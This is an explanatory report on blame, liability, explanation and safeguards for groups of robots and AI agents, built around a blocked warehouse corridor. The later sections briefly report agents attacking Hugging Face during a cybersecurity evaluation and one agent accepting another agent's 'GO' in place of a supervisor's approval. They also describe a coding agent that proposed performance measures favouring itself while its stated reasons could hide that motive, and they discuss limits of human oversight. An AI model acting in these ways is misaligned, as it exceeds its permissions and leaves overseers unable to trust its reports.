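The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the maximum penalty to avoid dividing by zero, which this example leaves out. With two large shelves and one small one, and a maximum penalty of 6, robot A could have brought the penalty down to 0 by carrying a small shelf, so its score is ½ × (6 + 6 − 0) = 6. B's score is the same. Nothing C could have carried would have cleared the corridor, so its score is ½ × (6 + 6 − 6) = 3. The scores add up to 15, so A and B each get 6 × 6/15 = 2.4, and C gets 6 × 3/15 = 1.2.

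| Method | Three large shelves (A, B, C) | Two large shelves (A, B) and one small (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference method | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 0 |
| Shapley value | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 0 |
| RECON | 2, 2, 2 | 2.4, 2.4, 1.2 |

C gets part of the blame for a blockage that it could neither cause nor prevent, because the maximum penalty inside the brackets gives every robot a score of 3 before any adjustment for what the robot could have done differently. Rustagi and Saisubramanian include this term to keep the values between zero and the maximum, since a robot whose alternatives were all worse could otherwise get negative blame. They say that a robot already doing its best gets less blame than the others, which is true of C, but its share is still above zero.

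The effect grows with the number of harmless robots. With ten small-shelf robots instead of one, their combined score would be 30, compared with 12 for A and B together, so the ten would receive 71% of the penalty.

This probably does little damage in planning. C's own task still comes first, so at worst the penalty pushes C towards another route that is about as good. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also revise plans in order of blame, starting with the most blamed robots, and the formula still ranks A and B above C. But an operator billed on these figures would have good reason to dispute the charge.

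Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots cooked soup near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves through narrow corridors. RECON reduced the harm more than the competing methods, including one based on the difference method, even when only half the robots changed their plans. Some harm could remain after every robot had changed its plan, because the robots were not allowed to sacrifice their tasks. With 100 robots, the calculation took about 4 minutes in the coral setting, 12 minutes in the warehouse and nearly three and a half hours in the kitchen.

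They also ran the coral task with two real robots on an indoor course where the robots could not avoid all harm. The share of harmful states fell from 40.33% with the original plans to 10.33% with an extended version of RECON that learns to predict penalties in new situations. It fell only to 38.86% with the difference method, which had no such extension, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blame formula. The simulations support the formula better, because the basic version of RECON beat the difference method there too.

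All of this assumes that somebody knows about the harm and can measure it. The monitor needs a model of the penalty from its designers or from human feedback, so RECON could not have detected that people needed the corridor. RECON also assumes that one robot's movements never affect another's, but robots in a real corridor would get in one another's way. A central monitor is easy to arrange within a single fleet, but competing companies would have to let it see their plans and then accept its penalties.

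### What the group could have done

The Shapley value measures how much harm an agent adds, which is a poor guide to moral blame because someone may add a great deal of harm without any way of knowing it. Friedenberg and Halpern start from an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which a person's blame depends on how much less likely they believed they could make the outcome, and on what they believed they would have to give up to do so.

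That definition fails for groups. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each expects many others to overfish, so he believes his own restraint would be pointless, and everybody overfishes. Because these beliefs are correct, each fisherman's blame under the definition is close to zero, even though together they wiped out the fish.

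Friedenberg and Halpern therefore look at what the group could have done by coordinating:

blame of a group = reduction in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

The reduction and the cost both come from the coordinated plan that gives the highest result. N sets how much cost matters compared with the harm. The fishermen as a group carry a lot of blame if they could have agreed on a fine for overfishing at little cost, but little blame if they had no common language and could not have made an agreement. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

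Suppose the operators of the three warehouse robots could have agreed on a timetable at a cost of $200, which would have cut the chance of a blockage from 100% to 10%. If N is $1,000, the group's blame is 0.9 × (1,000 − 200)/1,000 = 0.72. If the timetable needed all three operators, each gets 0.24. If one of them owned the building and could have imposed the timetable alone for the same cost, that operator gets the whole 0.72, even though its robot was no worse than the others.

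People who did the right thing can also get some blame. In another example, five of seven committee members vote against a bill that needs four votes to pass. One member who voted no has a degree of blame of 0.073. Another, who held the same beliefs but could have changed her vote more easily, has 0.120. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have joined in putting pressure on the rest. By the same logic, C's operator might deserve a little blame if it saw the jam coming and could easily have warned the others.

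Ignorance does not always excuse an operator, because the definition can be applied using any set of beliefs, including those the operator ought to have had. Friedenberg and Halpern give the comparison of a drunk driver who sincerely thinks it is safe to drive. An operator who never asked who else used the corridor would be in a similar position.

They admit that it may be impossible to describe every way a group could have coordinated, and their figures depend on costs and probabilities that people will dispute. There is also a deeper objection to dividing blame at all. The philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination and can't be credited to each ingredient in a fixed amount. He would presumably reject the requirement that individual shares add up to the group's blame. For an operator, though, the Shapley value has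 a practical advantage over the fishermen's excuse, because it doesn't clear everyone of blame.

### Finding the responsible agent in a log

Teams of language-model agents leave long written records, and many researchers are trying to find the source of a failure by analyzing these records automatically. They usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and treat the agent that made it as responsible.

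Finding where a mistake began is difficult because it can reappear in many later steps. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. Tracing where the information came from would lead back to the program, which was right. Guo and colleagues therefore check how each agent used what it received. Adding these checks raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while tracing the links between steps on its own gave mixed results.

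Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of failure. One common collection, Who&When, contains 184 runs that failed naturally. A newer one, Who&When Pro, starts from successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted an error into each run and kept the run only if it then failed, so the cause is known. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, and Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, report some of the most recent results:

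| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When (natural) | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA (156 steps on average) | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When (natural) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 runs from Who&When Pro (inserted) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro (inserted) | 85.1% | 90.9% |
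| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant (natural) | not reported | 27.1% |

The methods use different models and information, so small gaps between rows mean little. For instance, Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each task in Who&When but not in LongRCA. Finding the right agent is also easier than finding the right step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may speak many times, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

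The high scores on inserted errors probably overstate how well the methods work. Duan and colleagues' program still found the right step 86.75% of the time after they masked the content words and removed the task, which suggests that inserted errors leave superficial traces that a program can learn to detect. On agent software not included in its training, its accuracy fell to 49.03%, slightly below the 49.38% it would have got by always choosing the last step.

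Experts also disagree about which steps are at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. One might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, for example, while another might consider that a sensible plan. The researchers conclude that language models are better at this task than their scores suggest, because the scoring counts reasonable answers as wrong. A programmer can use a model's answers as a list of things to check, but if an operator faces a claim, a second expert may well name a different agent.

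These methods can already help with repairs. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual method. Errors matter more in court, where a wrong diagnosis could make the wrong company pay rather than just waste some of an engineer's time.

The idea of a decisive error also fails for the harms that matter most here. With three large shelves in the corridor, correcting any one robot's decision leaves the corridor blocked, so there is no decisive error. With two large shelves, correcting either decision would clear the corridor, and the convention of choosing the earliest error attributes the whole 6 minutes to the robot that entered first. Even a method that found every decisive error would therefore miss the first case and misdescribe the second. Most of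 the test runs are also failures to complete a user's task, but a team can complete its task and still harm a bystander.

### Who has to pay

Legal liability does not exactly match causal share or moral blame. Suppose the two large shelves block the corridor during an evacuation and a worker gets hurt. B's operator had earlier refused a timetable proposed by A's operator. C's operator owns the warehouse and employs the worker. A and B have equal causal shares, but most people would blame B's operator far more than A's. C contributed nothing, yet in many countries C's operator or its insurer would have to compensate the worker, because employers must cover injuries at work regardless of fault.

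The kind of wrong, if any, also matters. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, distinguishes between agent behaviour that merely departs from what people expect and behaviour that breaks a legal rule, and treats crimes as a subset of the latter. Blocking an escape route probably breaks a legal rule, but keeping workers waiting for 6 minutes may not.

Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands", from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, for the difficulty of assigning responsibility within a group. With autonomous agents, the problem is clearest in negligence claims, where the injured person generally must show that a particular operator failed to take reasonable care. If robots from several operators together injure someone, and the court decides that testing each robot alone was reasonable care, the injured person gets nothing from any of the operators, even if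 better coordination would have prevented the injury.

If the court finds several operators at fault, joint and several liability can spare the injured person from dividing the harm among them. Each liable party then owes the full amount, and whoever pays can try to recover part of it from the others. Suppose three operators are liable in equal shares for a visitor's $60,000 loss, and one is bankrupt. If each owed only its own share, the visitor would get $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the visitor can collect all $60,000 from either solvent operator, and the operators bear the risk that one of them cannot pay.

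This doesn't mean that each operator deserves all of the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that the law considers other factors when setting the payment, and that blame matters again when the operator who paid seeks a contribution from the rest. The methods for dividing harm could be useful at that stage. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases where the damage from one party's act depends on what earlier parties did. The results seemed to fit some past judgments well. However, joint and several liability is not available everywhere, and many American states have restricted it.

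Market-share liability applies when the injured person can't tell whose product did the harm. It began with *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 decision of the Supreme Court of California. The claimant's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage that later caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it. Many companies had made the drug, and decades later the daughters could seldom show which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed claims against the makers in proportion to their share of the market. A company with 30% of the market would owe $30,000 of a $100,000 loss.

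This rule would not help in the corridor, where everyone knows which robots were present. It fits better when one of many interchangeable agents did the damage and left no trace of its operator. For example, three companies might run copies of the same agent on one system, and one copy might delete a customer's files. However, courts have mostly limited market-share liability to practically identical products, and two copies of a model with different instructions may not qualify.

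### European rules on products and AI systems

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, so for some years a single accident could involve some robots covered by the old rules and others by the new ones.

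The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A robot could therefore be defective because of how it behaves near other robots, even if it is safe alone. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

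But the directive applies mainly to makers, importers and sellers. It usually doesn't cover a company that only deploys an agent, unless that company has substantially modified the product. It also covers only certain kinds of damage, chiefly death, injury, and the loss of private property or data. An employee who waits 6 minutes has no claim under it, and neither does an applicant whom five hiring programs wrongly reject. A tenant who overpays because of pricing software has no claim under it either, though competition law may help. The makers of three separate robots could also argue that nobody would have expected people to use their products together.

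The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems and lets authorities enforce them, but it gives injured people no general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025. Claims that fall outside the product rules therefore depend mostly on each country's own law.

The Act does address some harms from systems that each comply with it. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants, although most of its duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Providers of such systems must monitor them after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it can still require the company responsible to remove the risk.

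Both provisions apply to one system at a time. Suppose five compliant hiring programs together shut out the same good applicants, as in the earlier example. An authority could use Article 82 only if it judged that an individual program presented the risk. Each provider could reply that its program rejects no more good applicants than the law allows, and that the applicants would not have been shut out if the other four programs had differed from it. The authority could answer that each program presents a risk in the market where employers use it. That seems a reasonable reading of the Act, but the authority would still have to decide which provider should change its program, and Article 82 has no rule for choosing.

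## Explaining and supervising a group of agents

An authority that has to decide which of five hiring programs should change needs to know how the programs produced the outcome together. Other people need explanations of group behaviour too, but of different things. In the corridor with three large shelves, four people might ask:

| Person | What they need to know | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
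| Worker trying to get past (bystander) | What the robots will do next | The corridor will be clear in 6 minutes |
| Customer waiting for a delivery (user) | Why the outcome treated them as it did | Two other orders were due sooner, so this one went last |
| Supervisor | Where to intervene | Move two robots out, because moving one leaves the corridor blocked |
| Investigator | How the blockage arose | Three planners each chose the shortest path, and nothing limited how many robots could enter |

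### Why three true explanations are not enough

Suppose each of the three robots explains its route by saying, "I took the shortest path." All three statements are true, but they don't explain the blockage, because each robot would have said the same on a day when it had the corridor to itself and nobody had to wait. An explanation of the blockage has to include the fact that at least two large shelves were in the corridor at once, since that is what was different this time.

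Asking each robot what would have happened if it had gone another way doesn't help either, because the other two would still have blocked the corridor. It is more useful to consider the robots together. If any two had gone another way, the workers could have passed. A robot can't work this out from its own records unless they include the other robots' positions.

### Summaries of what the group does

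A summary of how a group usually behaves can help people predict what it will do next. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents a program that produces such summaries for simulated robots that learned to cooperate by trial and error. The program records many runs and reduces each situation to yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has found an accident victim. It counts how often one situation leads to another, finds the most probable path from start to finish, and shows that path as a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each step.

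One method condensed a simulated rescue with 63 situations and 577 transitions into a chart with three columns. The chart shows a drone and a ground robot rescuing the victim, two ground robots clearing an obstacle, and the drone putting out a fire. When 116 people answered questions about the robots, they got 1.8 out of 2 right on average with charts and 0.9 with animations.

When robots act independently, without a common clock, their actions are harder to summarise because the order of their tasks may be unknown. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) uses diagrams with a box for each task, labelled with the robots that did it, and an arrow from one box to another when the same robot did the first task and then the second. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, either could have come first. With summaries based on these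 diagrams, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate chart for each robot.

The researchers warn that separate charts can mislead, because the most likely behaviour of each robot may not match the most likely behaviour of the group. Suppose two of the warehouse robots set out together on every trip, and each uses the corridor 40% of the time and a longer route 60% of the time. They block the corridor whenever both use it. Each robot's own chart would show the longer route, regardless of how the two robots' choices are related. But they would block the corridor on 40% of trips if they always chose alike, on 16% if they chose independently, and on none if they never chose it together.

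A joint summary also has limits, because a group may not have a typical plan. With nine robots and seven tasks, 100 simulated runs produced 100 different diagrams, so each diagram described only one run. Boggess and colleagues point out that the number of arrows per diagram took only six different values. But two diagrams with the same number of arrows can show very different plans.

### Asking "why not?"

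Users and supervisors often want to know why the agents didn't do something else. The 2022 program can answer questions such as "Why don't these two robots remove the obstacle?" It collects the situations in which robots removed the obstacle, compares them with the current one, and looks for the shortest description of the difference. In one example, the answer was that neither robot had detected the obstacle.

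Participants got 5.2 of 6 questions right with these answers, but only 2.3 with answers from a method adapted from one for single robots. The older method could leave out the need for a partner and include irrelevant details. This is good evidence that people need information about cooperation, although a stronger rival method would probably have narrowed the gap. The researchers also had to specify in advance which facts and partnerships mattered. In the warehouse, the program could not mention the blocked workers unless somebody had listed them.

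*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), by the same three researchers, extends this to whole plans. In its example, a user proposes that the robots clear an obstacle, then robot I rescues the victim alone, and finally the others fight the fire. The program's output lists two problems with this plan. The robots must fight the fire before clearing the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. The comparison method reports only the first problem, so a user who fixed it would still have a plan that fails.

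The program works out these rules from how the trained robots behave. "The fire must come first" therefore means that these robots always deal with the fire first, which might be physically necessary or just something they learned in training. A supervisor who doesn't know this could give up a good plan.

The 2025 version also marks uncertain conditions, for example by stating that a task "may" need to come first. In a test with 21 people, it led to more correct answers on every type of question, but the participants saw only four robots with four tasks. For a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when the robots do a task contained 153 possible conditions and no definite ones, so few people would be able to use it.

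These methods need a list of possible tasks and many comparable runs, so they are poorly suited to language-model agents. A list written before OpenAI's cybersecurity test would probably not have included "turn a shared service into a message board". Someone investigating a group of these agents has to rely mostly on its logs, and it is difficult to identify the responsible agent from them for the reasons given in the previous section.

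### Plans a supervisor can check

Some supervisors have to approve a plan before the robots move. If a map shows every route at once, lines cross wherever two robots use the same spot, even if they do so an hour apart. In 2020, Almagor and Lahijanian proposed dividing the plan into stages so that no two routes touch within a stage, and drawing a separate picture of each stage. The supervisor then only has to check that no lines touch in any picture.

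If the three warehouse robots use the corridor one after another, the plan needs at least three pictures. Sending one robot by another route might reduce this to two, but that robot would travel further. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) presents programs that search for plans with few pictures. Such plans are often longer, and finding them can take far more computing as the map grows, even with two robots. The quickest approach sometimes fails to find a plan when one exists.

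Kottinger and colleagues argue that people can check the pictures easily because the brain detects crossing lines at an early stage of vision. But the pictures show only robots, so a plan could pass the check even if it kept workers waiting. This would happen if three shelves moved through the corridor close behind one another without colliding. If someone included the workers' route, a planner could treat it as another line that nothing may touch.

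### Explaining a compromise

A planner may have several equally good plans that differ in which agent has to wait. In an example from *Flexible and Explainable Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (2021), an engineer asks why Robot 2 waits before setting off. The program shows that Robot 2 doesn't have to wait by presenting another optimal plan, in which Robot 1 waits instead. If the robots were carrying parcels for two customers, the customers would care which plan the program chose.

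In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) argue that when a decision is a compromise between several people, explanations of it should take other people's preferences into account. In their example, a shared taxi drops Alice off before Bob. The service could tell Bob that this adds 5 minutes to his trip, whereas dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers. It could also tell him that sharing saves him $10, or that Alice has to teach at 8 a.m.

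Kraus and colleagues suggest generating several explanations and using machine learning to choose the one that will satisfy the user most. This is risky even if every explanation is true. In the example, Alice pays $30 and Bob pays $25. If the service actually drops off the higher-paying passenger first, it could still tell Bob about the 5 and 15 minutes and mislead him about how it treats him. An auditor could test for this by swapping the fares and checking whether the drop-off order changes. Kraus and colleagues recognise that concealing information raises ethical questions but leave them open.

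Explanations can also compromise privacy. Suppose Bob and Alice each have to teach for four hours, but not at the same time. Bob would like to finish by 3 p.m., but he can't start before 9 and Alice can't teach after 2. If each teaches in a single block, the only timetable that works has Bob teaching from noon to 4. The school can't explain this to Bob without revealing something about Alice, even if it leaves out her name, because they are the only two teachers.

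### Crossing in front of several driverless cars

Some designers want driverless cars to have outside displays, called external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), that tell pedestrians what the car is doing. A car that stops might show "Walk". On a road with two lanes, this message has the same weakness as "I took the shortest path", because it can be right about the car that shows it while a car in the other lane may not stop.

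In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such displays in virtual reality on 45 people aged 20 to 28, with cars approaching in two lanes. In the risky trials, only the cars in one lane gave way. The displays on those cars misled some participants into paying too little attention to the other lane. "Walk" and "Stop" misled people more often than "Braking" and "Driving", probably because "Braking" is plainly about one car. But "Braking" and "Driving" took more mental effort and were more distracting.

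The researchers counted people as misled if they spent less time looking at the dangerous lane and waiting for it than was normal in other trials. A quick but correct decision could therefore count as a mistake, so the study gives better evidence of where people's attention went than of how many would have been hit.

Linking the cars might solve the problem, because a car could then take the other lane into account. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared linked signals with separate ones and with none. In their virtual street, the nearest car always stopped, but the traffic in the second lane did not always do so. With separate signals, each stopped car projected a green crossing onto the road. With linked signals, one car projected a red crossing until both lanes were safe, and then a green one.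 Each of the 32 participants made nine attempts to cross, three with each system:

| | No signals | Separate signals | Linked signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 96 attempts | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Average time before crossing, from when the nearest car began to brake | 12.8 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 12.2 seconds |

The differences in collisions could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that signals are dangerous or that they protect people. Yet people felt safer with either kind of signal than with none. All 29 collisions happened in the second lane. Participants blamed 13 on misjudging distance or time, partly because of the limits of virtual reality, and 10 on assumptions about what the cars would do, such as that driverless cars would always stop.

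Only three collisions came from misreading a signal, and all three involved separate signals. Two people took a green crossing to mean that the whole street was safe. The third person had learned about linked signals before the experiment and assumed that these cars were linked too. Teaching people about a new system can therefore put them at risk while cars with the old system are still on the road.

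The linked signals also confused people by combining a zebra crossing, which means people can walk, with red, which means stop. Tran and colleagues intended the combination to mean "cross with care", but some participants refused to cross and others ignored the colour. Even some who had read about the design beforehand found it confusing. A clearer signal might work better, so the result is stronger evidence against this design than against linking cars in general.

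### How many agents can one person supervise?

Supervisors need time as well as information. Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate how many agents one person can supervise without leaving any waiting, a number they call the fan-out:

fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone / time it needs from the supervisor) + 1

If each agent can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs the supervisor for 1 minute, the fan-out (the number of agents one supervisor can handle) is 9/1 + 1 = 10. After helping one agent, the supervisor can spend a minute with each of the other nine and return to the first just as it needs help again.

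This only works if the agents take turns. If all ten call at once, the last one waits 9 minutes. Even if they call independently, some calls will overlap. Suppose the averages stay at 9 minutes and 1 minute, but both times vary at random. Queueing theory then gives:

| Agents | Average wait for the supervisor | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
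| 15 | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

If the agents took turns perfectly, nine of the ten would be working at any moment. Adding five agents more than doubles the wait but increases the number working by only 1.3 on average. The calculation also assumes that agents need help independently of one another, which was not true of Waymo's cars during the blackout.

Both times in the formula can change when agents share an environment. A robot that runs for 9 minutes before getting stuck when it is alone may get stuck every 4 minutes when other robots are around. The supervisor may then need 2 minutes to work out which robot to move first, a problem Smith raised about robotaxis blocking one another. The fan-out is then 4/2 + 1 = 3, so a company that based its staffing on tests of single robots would have less than a third of the supervisors it needs.

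Supervisors of software agents spend much of their time reading. If approving an action takes 1 minute, but the supervisor first needs 2 minutes to read what the agent has done, the fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4. A supervisor who skips the reading can handle ten agents again, but approves actions without knowing what led to them.

The formula also assumes that agents ask for help when they need it. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face got approval from another agent rather than a supervisor. To catch this, a person would have had to read the message board, which received more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. At ten seconds each, that would take about 194 hours, more than the 144 hours in those six days. Staff had also let the evaluation continue after an earlier warning, so time was not the only problem.

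Having other agents do the reading would save time, but the AI readers Wijk and colleagues used were often unreliable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for an Australian government department, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail. It also points out that when agents belong to several organisations, no single organisation controls them all. A supervisor might therefore spot the jam in the corridor at once but have authority over only one of the three robots, and moving that one would not clear the jam.

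The Hugging Face incident shows that supervision can fail when there are very many agents, but not at what number it starts to fail. An experiment could give supervisors one, five or twenty software agents, plant the same mistakes in each group, and count how many the supervisors catch before any harm occurs. The number at which supervision starts to fail would probably depend heavily on the task, as the two times in the formula do.

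### Does explanation protect people?

People can misjudge whether an explanation has helped them. In the 2022 study by Boggess and colleagues, participants got twice as many answers right with charts as with animations, but their ratings of the two for understanding and trust did not differ significantly. The result was similar for the summaries in the 2025 study, even though Boggess and colleagues told participants their scores before asking for ratings. An operator who chose between explanations by asking people which they understood better could easily pick the worse one.

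Trust can also rise without a clear gain in understanding. Tran's participants trusted the cars more with separate signals than with none, but did not find them significantly more understandable. The difference in understandability was close to significant, so the signals may have helped a little. Kraus and colleagues also cite an experiment by Papenmeier and others in which explanations did not increase trust.

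*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) tested how people respond to explanations of joint decisions. The explanations raised satisfaction, though it stayed low, and made people less inclined to complain. This is welcome when the decision was reasonable, but it also means operators get fewer warnings about bad decisions. None of the warehouse robots measures whether workers can get through the corridor, so operators may find out about a problem only if a worker complains. A worker who accepts "the robots took the shortest path" as a good reason may never do so.

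An agent's stated reason can also be incomplete or false. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, the Rust agent proposed performance measures that it expected to favour Rust. If a user had asked why it proposed them and it had answered only that they were fair, it would have left out that expectation.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence, since Fish and colleagues changed a pricing agent's behaviour by replacing its reasoning. An investigator can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If a robot reports that it is waiting because the corridor is occupied, the investigator can clear the corridor and see whether the robot moves. With a group, the investigator may have to change several agents at once.

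An accurate explanation that people understand protects them only if they can act on it in time. A worker who learns that the corridor will be blocked for 6 minutes can use another door if there is one, but in a fire the information won't help the worker escape if there isn't.

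## Safeguards in the agents and in the shared environment

If three shelves block a corridor during a fire, explaining the blockage won't free someone trapped behind them. Engineers can try to prevent it by changing how each robot makes its decisions. They can also use a system-level safeguard, which is a rule or device in the shared environment rather than inside any one agent, such as a gate that admits one shelf at a time.

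### Agents that count other people's losses

None of the warehouse robots' goals mentions the workers, so an obvious remedy is to add them. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a way to do this for agents that learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. When several agents act at the same time, the considerate one maximises:

own weight × own reward + sum over the others of (weight on that other × its expected reward)

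The agent ignores anyone it gives a weight of zero. In a simulated workshop, two agents each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. The researchers set the first agent's weight on itself to 1 and varied its weight on the second agent.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
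| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the second gains 90, so the first will return it if it gives the second agent's points more than 1/90 the weight of its own. Letting the second agent go first only moves 8 points from one to the other, so in this case that small weight was enough to produce all of the combined gain.

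Larger weights on others' interests can cause problems. In another example, an agent gave a garden owner's interests ten times the weight of its own. It sacrificed 50 points to fence off the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer path. People may not appreciate an agent that puts others first either. In a user study of merging traffic in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), participants rated the car that served only the human driver's interests as the least considerate. The researchers suspect it looked irrational because it seemed to act at random even after the driver had changed lanes.

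To be considerate, an agent needs to estimate whom its actions affect and how much those people could lose. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has a range of estimates, each with a probability. They suggest getting these from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not try to. They also acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, so someone has to decide how to weigh a robot's reward against a worker's time. If the robots have different owners, each owner bears the loss when its own robot is considerate and benefits when the other robots are. Each owner therefore has a reason to give others low weights and to exaggerate its own losses.

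Even well-informed, considerate robots can block the corridor, because the formula treats the other agents' behaviour as fixed. If each robot expects the other two to enter, it predicts that the workers will lose 6 minutes whatever it does. Its own entry then seems to add no delay, so all three enter. If each expected only one other robot to enter, it would count the full 6 minutes as the effect of its own entry and might wait. Consideration prevents the blockage only if the robots can also coordinate, which is why RECON, the method for revising robots' plans, relies on a central monitor.

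### Limits on joint actions

A shield is a program that works out which actions could lead to an unsafe situation and stops an agent from taking them. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that this works both while an agent is learning and after it is deployed. With several agents, a shield can check the joint action, which is the combination of actions they are all about to take. For the corridor, the rule could be that it never holds two large shelves at once. If two robots carrying large shelves tried to enter together, the shield would let one in and make the other wait, whatever their goals.

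The shield has to track every robot's position and how each action changes it. If each robot can be in 100 places, three robots have a million possible arrangements and ten have 10²⁰. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reduces the work by giving each part of the area its own shield, which monitors only the agents there. Before crossing a border, an agent requests to join the next shield's area. If that would be unsafe, it stays where it is.

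This comes with a proof of safety, which considerate agents cannot offer, but the proof covers only the written rule. Staying put can also be unsafe. A robot that stops at the corridor entrance may obey the rule about shelves and still be in a worker's way. For language-model agents, even writing the rule would be hard, because nobody can list everything they might do.

A shield can override only robots whose owners have connected them to it. One workaround is a contract under which each agent guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others meet their own guarantees, which lets engineers check the agents separately. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields on such contracts. But a robot whose owner has not agreed to a contract can still enter the corridor, and the other contracts then no longer guarantee that the corridor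 stays clear.

### Stopping to ask a person

An agent whose task conflicts with another agent's conduct can also stop and ask a person, as many did in Anthropic's codebase experiment. To do this, it must recognise that the other agent is causing the problem, know who has the authority to settle it, and be able to pause without doing damage. The agent that took a peer's "GO" as permission during the Hugging Face attack had paused correctly but didn't know who could authorise it to continue.

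Asking before overwriting another agent's work often takes much less time than repairing a mistake. Suppose a question takes 5 minutes to answer, and legitimate work that was overwritten takes 3 hours to repair. Asking then saves time on average whenever the chance that the work is legitimate exceeds 5/180, or about 3%.

That calculation assumes a quick answer. During the blackout, Waymo's cars stopped to ask, and the queue of requests made matters worse. A supervisor with too many requests may also start approving them without reading. When the agents have different owners, each agent can ask only its own, and the owners may give incompatible answers. An agent that stops while its rivals carry on may also lose to them, so its owner may be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

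### Rearranging the room

Sometimes it is easier to change the environment than the agent. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The robot shows a person some sample routes. The person chooses the change with the highest value of:

reduction in harm − cost of the change

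The robot then plans again, and the two repeat this until the remaining harm is tolerable or no further change is worth making. The robot does not need any information about the rug's importance. Amazon has made similar changes to help its warehouse robots, such as covering skylights to reduce glare.

The equivalent in the corridor might be a passing place. However, the method covers only one robot and harms that are not safety-critical. With three owners, the person would need to see all three sets of routes, because no single set shows the blockage.

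### What a corridor reservation costs

A reservation rule lets one robot at a time into the corridor. It needs no information about the robots' goals or about the workers. This example assumes that a crossing takes 6 minutes, that the robots don't slow one another down when they cross together, and that they can wait out of everyone's way.

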